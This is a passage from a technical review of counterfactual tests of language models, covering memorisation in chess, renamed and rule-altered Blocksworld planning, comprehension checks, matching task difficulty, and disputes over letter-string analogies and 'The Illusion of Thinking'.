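Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. The rules are the same in every position, and a player can check whether a move is legal by following a fixed procedure. A player who knows the rules might therefore slow down in an unfamiliar position, but should not break them more often.

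The random positions are harder in one respect, though. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions, and must use the next move to deal with the attack on the king. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others, so almost all of its illegal moves came from failing to notice or answer a check. Without much reasoning, the models also had trouble in other positions. Even when it was not in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the less familiar positions to 51.7% in the random ones.

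Claude reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens per answer in 200 of the 500 random positions because it began by reasoning in text instead of returning the requested answer. In the other 300, 54.3% of its moves were illegal. Those 300 are not a random sample, so this figure can't replace the original 72%, but it suggests that the limit partly accounts for the higher rate.

The quality of the moves is also hard to compare across the groups. Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that learned by playing against itself, made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the groups, a difference of nearly 14 times. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had about 16 times as much loss in random positions as in familiar ones, so a ratio of that size is not by itself evidence of memorisation. Comparing the models with a player that picks legal moves at random is more informative.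 When the researchers excluded illegal moves, none of the OpenAI models with little or no reasoning did better than such a player in the random positions.

GPT-5 played much better with more reasoning. Its answers averaged about 3,400 tokens for familiar positions and 17,000 for random ones. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage reduction in centipawn loss by the number of tokens, and find a reduction of 22.5% per thousand tokens in familiar positions and 3.8% in random ones. They take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

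That conclusion doesn't follow from the measure. The loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play in the random positions would have scored only 5.9% per thousand tokens. Any method that needs more calculation in harder positions will look inefficient by this measure. The longer answers and the much lower loss are equally consistent with a model that works out consequences but sometimes gets them wrong.

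The study tested the Gemini and Claude models only at their lowest reasoning settings and included no model released after February 2026, so it provides little evidence of what the leading models can do with more reasoning. It shows that skill at chess depends on familiar positions, but because it never changed a rule, it did not test whether a model can adapt its choices to a rule it has just read.

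### Altered rules in planning puzzles

An experiment could give a general language model a new goal, movement rule or constraint, have it choose its own actions, and score how good those actions are. No such results appear to have been published for the altered versions of chess and Nim described here, or for Blocksworld with limited table space. The closest Blocksworld test gave o1-preview impossible goals, which no plan could reach.

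Blocksworld would be easier to adapt than chess because it needs no special engine. An experimenter can limit how many blocks sit directly on the table by adding a fixed number of places to the PDDL rules. `put-down` then requires a free place and fills it, and `pick-up` frees it. Existing planners and validators can handle the new rules without modification.

Choosing the problems takes more thought, because a limit on table space can make most of them impossible. Suppose there are three blocks and the table has room for two. The blocks can be arranged in 12 ways, six with all three in one tower and six with a stack of two beside a single block. Pairing each starting arrangement with a different goal gives 132 problems. A block that starts in the middle of a tower or on top of a stack of two can never be moved to the table, because the other two blocks either fill both places or are above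 and below it. Only three other arrangements can therefore be reached from any start, and 96 of the 132 problems are impossible.

In each of the remaining 36, the shortest plan under the usual rules never needs a third place on the table. The all-purpose template would fail, but a model that ignored the limit and looked for the shortest plan would get all 36 right. Success would therefore show that the model was not using the template, but not that it had taken the new rule into account.

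A fourth block makes a better problem possible. Suppose the table has room for three blocks, with A on B and with C and D standing alone. The goal is to have B on A, with A, C and D on the table. The four-step plan for swapping two blocks would normally work, but its second step, `put-down A`, is illegal here because B, C and D occupy all three places. One valid plan first stacks C on D, then puts C back on the table at the end: `pick-up C`, `stack C D`, `unstack A B`, `put-down A`, `pick-up B`, `stack B A`, `unstack C D`, `put-down C`.

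To find this plan, a model has to move a block that is already in its goal position, because this makes a later step possible. Nothing in the usual four-step plan suggests that move. But the new plan is twice as long, so a model that failed might just have made an ordinary mistake. To check for this, the experimenter would need to compare its results with those on eight-step problems under the usual rules.

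## Checking that the new names and rules were understood

A model that fails the four-block problem with limited table space may have planned badly, overlooked the limit, or read the limit correctly and then reverted to the ordinary Blocksworld rules partway through its answer. Failures on renamed tasks are ambiguous too, because a model that misreads what `province` stands for will write bad plans even if it can plan well. Experimenters can use several controls to separate these causes.

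Before testing whether a model understood the new names and rules, researchers need to check the altered description itself, because a mistake there would mislead even a careful reader. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) prints a renamed Blocksworld prompt with such a mistake. Since `craves` replaces "is on top of" and `province` replaces "clear", an object should be a province if no other object craves it. In the printed prompt, an object is a province if it does not crave any other object, which reverses the relation and makes the bottom block of a tower clear instead of the top one. The prompt also keeps the words "from on top of" in its rule for `feast`, which reveals that the objects are stacked.

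### Comprehension checks

Wu and colleagues paired each altered task with a comprehension check, a much simpler question that comes with the same description of the altered conditions. Its answer must differ between the original and altered conditions, so that a model ignoring the description gets it wrong.

For base-nine addition, the model has to name the whole number that follows a given one. The number after 8 is 9 in base ten but 10 in base nine. Only numbers ending in 8 reveal which base the model is using, since 27, for example, is followed by 28 in both. Just 8 of the 72 two-digit numbers in base nine end in 8, so a model that counted in base ten would get about 89% of a random selection right. Wu and colleagues wanted to see the model carry after an 8 and not carry elsewhere. A single average over both kinds of number could hide a complete failure on those ending in 8.

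The researchers admit that the checks are heuristic, because they relied on intuition to choose questions simpler than the task. When a check requires part of the ability under test, failing it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the new rules. In base nine, for example, naming the number after 8 requires the same carry as adding 2 to 7. A model that answers "9" may have overlooked the base, or it may have understood the base but been unable to carry.

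The other checks differ in difficulty. In chess, the model only has to say where the knights and bishops start. In ThonPy, it has to look up an item in a list, which is a very short version of the task. In SET, it has to judge whether three cards are valid under the altered rule, and the task itself is to make that judgement for several possible cards. Passing an easy check shows only that the model noticed the change, while passing a harder one shows that it can use the new rule. However, a model may fail a harder check for the same reasons that it fails the task.

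GPT-4 usually did well on the checks, so it probably did not overlook the altered conditions. Other models sometimes did well on a check under the original conditions but badly under the altered ones, which Wu and colleagues regard as further evidence that the models were fitted too closely to the original task. They also argue that some drops in score, such as from near-perfect to near-zero in arithmetic, are large enough to support this conclusion even where a model did badly on the check. But in arithmetic, a model that misread the base would also score near zero, because the test left out sums with the same answer in both bases.

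Passing a check doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the rule throughout a longer task. In one of the group's tasks, the model had to write code that draws an object upside down or rotated. As a check, it also had to add a line at the top of the picture, and that line should end up flipped or rotated too. In several published examples, GPT-4 got the line right but drew the house or penguin in the same picture the usual way up.

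| Check | Altered task | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| passed | solved | The model took in the change and probably used it. |
| passed | failed | The model noticed the change but lost track of it, slipped back, or could not find a solution. |
| failed | failed | Misreading and lack of ability are both possible. |
| failed | solved | The check was unclear, or the solution did not depend on the change. |

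Questions about a planning task can check understanding at several levels. The renamed two-block problem, for example, starts with `craves a b`, `planet b`, `province a` and `harmony`. To say which facts `attack` requires, the model only has to find a line in the prompt. To say whether `attack b` is possible now, it has to apply that line (it isn't possible, because `province b` is missing). To list all the facts after `feast a b`, it has to do one full computation of *T*.

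The deceptive names make some of these questions too easy. A model could correctly guess from ordinary English that `attack b` leads to `pain b`, or that `feast a b` requires `craves a b`. A better question is whether b is still a `planet` after `attack b`, because the answer can't be guessed from English. For the table with two places, a good question is whether the hand can lift A off B and put it down on the table when C is already beside B. It can in ordinary Blocksworld, but not under the new rule.

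### Glossaries, several namings and gradual renaming

A glossary goes further than a check because it gives the model the meanings of the new names. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems with one. If a model's score did recover, the cause would be unclear, because a glossary that mentions blocks and tables makes the rules easier to read but also brings back words that may trigger a template. An experimenter could reduce this ambiguity by defining the names without mentioning blocks, for example by defining `province` as "free to be moved". A recovery would then be stronger evidence that the model had trouble reading the renamed rules. This ambiguity affects rule-changed tasks less, since a fuller explanation of the limit on table space doesn't give the model a template that works.

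Testing a model with several sets of new names shows how much its performance depends on the choice of words, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in Obadinma and Zhu's experiment. If performance drops with every set, the drop can't be due to one unlucky word. It may still come from a general difficulty with unfamiliar words, so this control doesn't distinguish reading failures from planning failures either.

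Gradual renaming replaces a few names at a time in the same problems. Accuracy should decline steadily if each unfamiliar name makes the problem slightly harder to follow. If the model instead depends on recognising Blocksworld, accuracy should stay high while enough familiar names remain and then fall sharply. A steady decline in average accuracy could fit either explanation, though, because the model might fail suddenly after a different number of replacements in each problem. Partial renaming may also encourage slips. When the rules still use `stack` but have renamed `unstack` to `act4`, a model could easily write the familiar `unstack` instead.

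### Sorting the errors

An experimenter learns more from failed plans by recording how each one failed. These three plans fail on the renamed two-block problem, where the goal is `craves b a`.

| Plan | What goes wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| `unstack a b`, `put-down a`, `pick-up b`, `stack b a` | The renamed domain has no actions with these names. | unparseable |
| `attack b`, `overcome b a` | `province b` does not hold at the start. | not allowed |
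| `feast a b`, `succumb a` | Each step is legal, but `craves b a` is still false at the end. | goal not reached |

The unparseable plan is a correct solution in the old vocabulary, but a strict program would classify it as gibberish. If a model writes many plans like this, it has recognised Blocksworld and failed to translate its answer into the new names. An experimenter can test for this by replacing the old names with the new ones and running the validator again.

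An illegal step is harder to diagnose than a legal plan that misses the goal, because the model may have misread a precondition, lost track of the facts, or moved straight towards the goal without checking. A model that writes only legal steps but misses the goal has applied the rules correctly in the steps it wrote, so its mistake is more likely to be in its choice of actions. However, validators stop at the first illegal step, so they usually count a long plan that would also have missed the goal as illegal. This makes poor planning look rarer than it is.

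A model's return to the original task is easier to detect when the rules have changed than when only the names have. For example, putting a block on a full table is legal in ordinary Blocksworld but illegal under the new limit. If most of a model's illegal steps break this limit, it is probably following the old rules. Renaming doesn't change which moves are legal, so the only sign that a model has returned to the original task is its use of the old names.

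### Forty problems renamed in stages

Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld problems at five levels of renaming. The domain has nine names for actions and properties, so each level replaces about two more of them with labels such as `act3` and `pred7`. These labels are shorter than *PlanBench*'s random strings and have no misleading English meaning. The prompt includes the PDDL rules and the problem, but no solved example or explanation of the names.

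| Names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

Apart from the names, the shortest plans are identical at every level, so the drop can't be due to the problems themselves getting harder. Chance could explain it, but that isn't very likely. The intervals treat each level as a separate sample, but the problems are the same, so chance is better judged by counting how many problems changed from solved to unsolved and how many did the reverse. If 11 became unsolved and none became solved, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand experiments. If 19 became unsolved and 8 became solved, it would do so about once in twenty. The published totals are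 compatible with both.

The sample is too small to show the shape of the decline. Most of the loss came between 25% and 75%, which might suggest a tipping point, but the results at the last two levels differ by only one problem. Debnath and colleagues claim only that results differ between the two ends of the scale.

They also tested three smaller models, but on separate sets of ordinary and fully renamed problems. Qwen 2.5-14B solved 40% of the ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones, Gemma 2 9B went from 40% to 27.5%, and Mistral 7B solved nothing in either set. On the same sets, Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better on the renamed problems (35%) than on the ordinary ones (30%), which the researchers can't explain. This doesn't contradict the staged experiment, because the two sets contain different problems that may not be equally hard. But it shows how much results can vary with 40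 problems per set, and why it matters to rename the same problems. None of these four models is a reasoning model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about four points on much larger renamed problems, so we can't infer much about the leading models of 2026 from the size of the drop.

The answer format may have contributed to the drop. The model was prompted to think step by step but output only the plan, and answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. That is enough for a plan of a few steps, but perhaps not for long reasoning before it. The validator also required every line to be a well-formed action. Applied strictly, that rule would fail any answer that included reasoning. If unfamiliar names led the model to write out more of its reasoning, its score could have dropped even if it planned just as well.

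Debnath and colleagues report that the model never refused to answer, and attribute the whole drop to malformed and impossible actions, but they don't say how many there were of each. The breakdown matters because their validator fails any plan that uses an action name from outside the renamed domain. The 11 lost plans could therefore include some that were correct in the old vocabulary, which is a different kind of failure from taking an illegal step.

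Their definition of a refusal is also flawed because it counts empty answers. An empty plan is correct when the goal already holds at the start, and a random sample of 40 of the 126 problems would contain about five such cases. If the sample did contain such cases, a refusal rate of zero means the model wrote unnecessary actions for all of them.

### Poor reading or poor planning?

Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to "semantic interpretability", meaning how easily the model can make sense of the vocabulary. Their experiment does isolate the effect of the names. But new names can both make the rules harder to read and deprive a model of its templates, and the experiment has no comprehension check to separate these two effects.

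A small reading problem could explain the whole drop from 67.5% to 40.0%, with no change in how the model chooses its actions. For a typical four-step plan, if errors are equally likely and independent at every step, those success rates correspond to about 91% and 80% accuracy per step. Detecting this 11-point fall would take a few hundred one-step questions for each version.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers showed Qwen 2.5-72B twenty problems from other domains with the lengths of their shortest plans, then asked it to rate the difficulty of new problems. Its ratings had a rank correlation with shortest plan length of 0.85 in ordinary Blocksworld and 0.72 in the renamed version (1 would be a perfect ordering). These results don't show that it understood the renamed problems, because counting the unmet facts in the goal gives correlations of 0.76 and 0.67 and requires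 no knowledge of what the actions do.

A better check would give the model a complete plan and ask which facts hold after each step. The model would have to apply the rules over as many steps as in planning, but would not have to choose the actions. If renaming lowered accuracy on this task as much as on planning, the model's trouble would be with reading and tracking the facts. If the model followed given plans equally well under both sets of names but found fewer plans itself under the new names, its trouble would be with finding plans, as expected if it had relied on templates.

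### Writing the rules instead of a plan

Another way to separate understanding from planning is to have the model describe the problem and a classical planner solve it. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) tested language models on English descriptions of planning problems, including 100 from Mystery Blocksworld. In one version of the test, the model wrote a plan. In the other, it wrote the complete PDDL for the rules and the problem, and a classical planner looked for a plan. VAL then checked every plan against the correct PDDL, which the model had not seen. The table gives GPT-4o's results for descriptions in the same style.

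| What GPT-4o wrote | Ordinary Blocksworld, correct plans out of 100 | Mystery Blocksworld, correct plans out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 29 | 0 |
| The PDDL, for a planner to solve | 89 | 70 |

GPT-4o could evidently extract most of the rules from the renamed descriptions, yet it did not produce a single valid plan from them. The PDDL results fell by about a fifth, from 89 to 70. If misread rules were the only new problem, planning would have fallen by a similar proportion, leaving about 23 correct plans. This estimate is rough because the two sets contain different problems, but it is still far above the actual result of 0.

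The test demands little understanding, though. The descriptions list what must be true before each action and what becomes true or false afterwards, so the model can translate them into PDDL almost line by line. Huang and Zhang describe the renamed task as extracting and translating symbols. The test shows that GPT-4o could find and copy the rules, but not that it could work out the result of a series of actions. It may have failed at planning partly because it lost track of the unfamiliar facts, not only because it lacked a template.

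Results for other models support the view that this is mostly transcription. The two Gemma 2 models wrote nearly perfect PDDL for the renamed problems, although the smaller one had succeeded on only 10 of the 100 ordinary ones. The Llama 3.1 models produced no PDDL that the planner could solve in either version. They made syntax errors such as writing `preconditions` where PDDL requires `precondition`. A model can therefore fail this test without misreading the description.

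### A model that kept using the old actions

Huang and colleagues found a much clearer case of a model slipping back. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 4,000 problems with correct plans from each of eight ordinary planning domains, then tested it on unseen problems. It solved 98.5% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems with plans of similar length to those in training. On Blocksworld with deceptive names, it solved none, and none of its plans was executable, because each contained at least one illegal step. Its success rate on Logistics fell from 100% to zero in the same way. Allowing five attempts per problem made no difference.

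The model mostly did not use the new vocabulary. Given a problem about `attack` and `feast`, it wrote actions such as "put down object 1", which mix the original verbs with an object that appears in neither version. It still did this when the researchers gave it the first step of the plan in the new vocabulary.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may have connected the renamed problem with Blocksworld, then treated it as an oddity and fell back on what it had learned in training. The model could have made this connection by recognising the phrasing, without comparing the rules, because their renamed prompt follows the original sentence by sentence, with lines such as "I can only attack or feast one object at a time".

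The researchers found that the model's actions often formed a legal sequence in ordinary Blocksworld, but that its objects did not correspond one-to-one with those in the renamed problem. Translating its answers back would therefore probably not have made them correct. The model was writing plausible Blocksworld plans for some other arrangement of blocks. It failed at reading, because it did not use the description it was given, but the result also shows how a model can produce orderly plans without working from the given problem.

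The same model could use new actions in other circumstances. The test also included two domains that were missing from its training but had ordinary names, Hanoi (moving discs between pegs) and Storage. After the basic training, 35% of its Hanoi plans and 1% of its Storage plans were executable, and none reached the goal. The researchers then trained another version on descriptions with the sentences in shuffled order, and had it state the preconditions and effects of each step. All of this version's plans for the two domains were executable, but none reached the goal. It had learned to follow unfamiliar rules but not to choose actions that reached the goal, and researchers could not have seen this from the 0% success rate alone.

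Even this version wrote no executable plans on the renamed domains. Its results on Hanoi and Storage show that it could use action names from outside its training, so new vocabulary alone can't explain the failure. The remaining possible causes are the strange meanings of the deceptive words and the close resemblance between the renamed prompts and its training prompts. Testing it with a prompt that kept the deceptive words but described the rules in a new sentence pattern would help distinguish between these causes.

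## Keeping the altered task as hard as the original

A model can understand the new names or rules and still score lower because the altered task is harder. To rule this out, an experimenter has to decide what "equally hard" means, because two tasks can be equally hard in one of several reasonable senses but not in another.

| Meaning of "equally hard" | After renaming | After a rule change |
|---|---|---|
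| Same structure: the same states, legal moves and shortest plan lengths | always true | often false |
| Same number of steps for a given method | true for a classical planner, false for a solver that translates | often false |
| Same success rate among people | has to be measured | has to be measured |

The two-block swap shows why renaming guarantees only the first of these. Its shortest plan has four steps under any names. But a solver that translates the problem into ordinary Blocksworld and then translates the plan back has to look up four initial facts, one goal fact and four actions. If each of these nine look-ups succeeds 99% of the time, translation errors alone will spoil about 9% of the solver's otherwise correct answers.

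A rule change can also alter a problem's structure, sometimes more than it appears to. Every problem with three blocks can be solved on an ordinary table, but most become impossible when the table has room for only two blocks.

### Number bases and melodies

Wu and colleagues tried to choose altered tasks that were as hard as the originals, but they concede that this is not always possible. An objective measure of difficulty may not exist. They write that one could argue that base eleven is harder than base ten because it has an extra digit, or that base nine is harder because its sums are longer on average.

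Both effects are small for two-digit addition. If all two-digit numbers are equally likely, 60% of sums have three digits in base ten and 61% in base nine. The extra digit in base eleven means there are 66 different pairs of digits to add, compared with 55 in base ten and 45 in base nine. By that measure base nine is the easiest of the three, but GPT-4 did worse in base nine than in base eleven.

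The selection of problems made a bigger difference. The base-nine sums that Wu's group kept are exactly those in which at least one column carries, and about 81% of them have three-digit answers. By contrast, about 24% of random base-ten sums involve no carrying. This mismatch can't explain GPT-4's low base-nine score when the prompt lacked the step-by-step phrase, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 of its base-ten sums right, including those with carries. It could explain part of the drop for a model that sometimes makes carrying errors.

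With melodies, whether the altered task is harder depends on how the tune is remembered. Wu and colleagues asked models for a particular note of a well-known tune, either in its usual key or in another one. A musician who remembers "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" as positions in a scale (1, 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 5) can name the notes equally easily in any key. Someone who remembers it as C, C, G, G, A, A, G has to recall the note and then transpose it. If recall and transposition each succeed 90% of the time, accuracy falls from 90% to 81%.

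Wu's group answers that the model could use either method, so relying on the longer one may itself be a sign that it depends too much on the usual key. This is a fair point, but such a model would still have a sound general method for transposing, and its lower score would not show that it was reciting.

### Small errors over many steps

The same problem is larger in planning because plans have many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes an *n*-step plan with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The next table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right under the usual names with the same model at 97% under new names, perhaps because it occasionally confuses two unfamiliar words.

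| Steps in the plan | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 88.5% | 7.5 |
| 8 | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 54.4% | 27.4 |
| 54 | 58.1% | 19.3% | 38.8 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 4.8% | 31.8 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 0.2% | 13.2 |

On 20-step plans, a two-point drop in per-step reliability lowers accuracy by 27 points, even though the model chooses its actions the same way under both sets of names. The drop in accuracy is largest at about 54 steps and shrinks on longer plans, because the model also fails most of the original problems. Two studies could therefore report very different drops for the same model just because they used plans of different lengths.

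Plotting accuracy against plan length can help test this explanation. Suppose the success rate is *c* × *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *c* is the chance that the model avoids errors affecting the whole problem, such as misreading the rules or choosing an unworkable approach, *p* is the chance that it gets each step right, and *n* is the number of steps. The logarithm of the success rate is then a straight line when plotted against *n*. If new names only make each step less reliable, the lines for the original and renamed tasks start from the same point at *n* = 0 and spread apart as plans get longer. If the names instead cause a failure that happens once per problem, such as not finding the template, the lines are parallel, and the model loses the same share of its successes on short plans as on long ones.

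A slight loss of accuracy per step could explain some of the published drops, but not all of them. If plans have eight steps, near the middle of the 2-to-16-step range of the *PlanBench* problems, GPT-4's fall from 210 correct plans to 1 would mean a fall from 88% to 45% accuracy per step. For o1-preview, going from 97.8% to 37.3% under random names would mean a fall from 99.7% to 88% per step. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6% of its successes on the much larger competition problems, which on 100-step plans would take a loss of only 0.06 percentage points per step.

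These figures are rough because they treat every problem as equally long. Still, slightly worse bookkeeping could easily explain a modest loss on long plans, but it doesn't explain the older models' losses on short plans well. GPT-4 also wasn't consistently better at problems with short plans, which is hard to explain if errors build up step by step.

Valmeekam and colleagues also looked past small slips by checking GPT-4's plans for ordinary Blocksworld problems against more forgiving rules, in which actions had no preconditions, never made any fact false, or both. Without preconditions, a plan that is sound except for one overlooked precondition passes. Even with both relaxations, about 39% of the plans failed to reach the goal, so many of GPT-4's errors were in its choice of actions.

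The plot has limits too. Longer plans usually involve more blocks and more goals that interfere with one another, so length reflects several kinds of difficulty. A model that copies templates will also make more copying errors in longer answers. If some problems are easier than others of the same length, the line will bend, because the long problems the model solves will mostly be the easy ones.

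The 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame, would suit this kind of test. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave it to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models, with one attempt per puzzle under each style of prompt. The puzzles' shortest solutions varied in length, and the researchers recorded whether each run succeeded and, if it failed, how it ended. The study used the ordinary puzzle, so repeating it with a renamed copy would supply the second line for the plot.

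### Output limits and impossible puzzles

A 2025 dispute over long plans exposed two more ways to mistake a flaw in a test for a lack of ability in the model. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. These included Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. The Apple group took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

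Critics replied that some of the puzzles required more text than the models could write. Moving *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs, 32,767 for fifteen and over a million for twenty. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens to write, they could list at most 6,400 moves, enough for twelve discs but not for thirteen, even if they used no tokens for reasoning.

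Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with help from Claude Opus. He reported that models could write a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs. He also pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Pairs of people have to cross a river without anyone being left in the wrong company, and a three-person boat can get at most five pairs across. Apple also tested models on six or more pairs with the same boat, and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen later said he had written the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles is correct.

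The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, defending the Apple paper, answered that models were already failing with eight discs, which require only 255 moves, few enough to fit easily within the limit. Writing the program is also a different task, because the Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses and a model can reproduce the program from memory without working through any moves.

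Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found that each side was partly right. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages. But they solved some River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones, so the most dramatic failure in the original paper had come from including puzzles with no solution.

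An abrupt collapse doesn't require a basic limit on reasoning either. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, would solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles, 36% of ten-disc puzzles and 2% of twelve-disc puzzles. Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so the share of puzzles solved falls sharply even though accuracy per move stays the same. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, which is the paper's more interesting finding.

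A token limit that leaves plenty of room on the original task can cut off answers on the renamed one. A step written with a random string takes more tokens than the same step written as `pick-up`. If it takes 12 tokens instead of 4, a 500-step plan grows from 2,000 tokens to 6,000. Models also tend to reason at greater length about renamed problems. If the limit cuts off their answers, it causes a drop in measured performance. A study can guard against this by setting the limit well above the longest answer it expects and reporting how many answers reached it in each version.

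Unlike renaming, changing the rules can make a problem unsolvable, so the experimenter has to run a classical planner on every rule-changed problem before using it.

### Altered alphabets and the dispute over counting

The longest argument about whether an altered task adds a hidden difficulty concerns letter-string analogies. In one such problem, `a b c d` becomes `a b c e`, and the solver has to change `i j k l` in the same way. Most people answer `i j k m`, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

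Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data. They wrote new problems with a made-up alphabet order and larger gaps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell ran a similar test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, then a larger one in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In the larger test, they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols in a stated order. The prompt always showed the alphabet in use. They also gave the problems to 263 people, four of whom failed attention checks.

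The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets. The columns show how many further differences the solver had to handle, such as a longer or reversed string.

| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

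On the simplest problems, people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, most of all with symbols. Judged by human accuracy, these altered problems were no harder than the originals. The pattern weakened on harder problems. With one further difference, people also did much worse when the alphabet consisted of symbols. With three, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

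Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet adds a different task. They argued that the solver has to convert letters into positions in the list to see how they are related, and that language models are bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it used programs to look up the letters' positions, and it then did about as well as people. GPT-4 without programs solved 21.7% of the problems. The program-writing version solved 22.5% when told not to use programs, so the improvement came from the programs and not from other differences between the two versions. Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step helped somewhat but left it well below people.

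In one of their problems, the made-up alphabet begins `x y l k w b f z t`, and `m` comes two places after `v`. Given that `q a h v` becomes `q a h m`, the model had to change `k w b f` in the same way. Its program found that the last letter's position in the alphabet had moved from 15 to 17. The model then moved two places on from `f` and correctly answered `k w b t`.

In their 2024 paper, Lewis and Mitchell had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They wrote that a solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet on the page, and doesn't need to know that `b` is the sixth letter. Changing the alphabet was meant to test that understanding. They added that the programs helped less with sorting letters or repairing a sequence, where turning letters into numbers is less useful.

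They could also point to their comprehension checks, in which GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one 97% of the time, even when those letters were out of their usual places. But Webb's group found that when two letters were at most two places apart, GPT-4 gave the correct interval between them only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking from the possible intervals at random.

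These results need not conflict, because they measure different things, on different alphabets and with different versions of GPT-4. In the comprehension check, the solver is told the relation and has to give the letter, whereas an analogy requires working out the relation from two letters. A model could therefore pass the check and still be unable to find the rule in the example. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) describe such failures in the first version of their paper. The program-writing GPT-4 got nine of ten problems wrong when they extended a sequence by a two-place jump. It assumed the interval was one and had not used a program to measure it.

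Both sides accept that GPT-4 had trouble working out how letters in a new order were related. They disagree about whether working this out is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate skill that the test also requires. The programs can't settle this, because they turn the altered problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve strange problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that the model came up with this restatement by itself. They limit their claim to analogy and accept that models may rely on retrieval in other kinds of reasoning.

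The same question arises for renamed plans, where a model has to keep track of what `province` and `harmony` stand for. One could copy Webb's experiment by giving the model a tool that lists the facts after each action but never suggests an action. If the model's score on renamed problems recovered, the bookkeeping would have been the obstacle. The closest result so far suggests otherwise, since repeated error reports from the validator rarely helped GPT-4 fix its renamed plans, though these reports did not list the full set of facts.

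Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues tested reasoning models in *I-RAVEN-X* on related puzzles, in which the solver completes a grid of symbols. They report that these models handle longer relations and wider ranges of values better than earlier language models do.

### Equally hard for whom?

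Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments show that a change can leave a task about as hard for people but make it much harder for a model. The solver had to find the missing entry in a grid of digits. In the original grids, the gap is always in the bottom right corner. When the researchers moved it to a random place, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. Replacing the digits with symbols, which is a renaming, made almost no difference to the accuracy of people or GPT-4.

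GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions, so it had probably not misunderstood the layout. A likelier cause is that when the gap comes last, the answer is the natural continuation of the text, which suits a program trained to predict what comes next. A person sees the whole grid at once and has no reason to prefer the last corner. The human results rule out that moving the gap makes the puzzle harder in general, but it may still make the puzzle harder to solve the way the model does.

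Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, drawn at random from the 600 they used for the models, with the same description of the rules and a solved example. Thirty-nine people (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for the shortest plan. With so few people, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 65% to 87%. GPT-4 solved 34% on similar prompts, far below that range, but o1-preview solved 97.8%, which is above it, so results on ordinary Blocksworld no longer show that people plan better than models.

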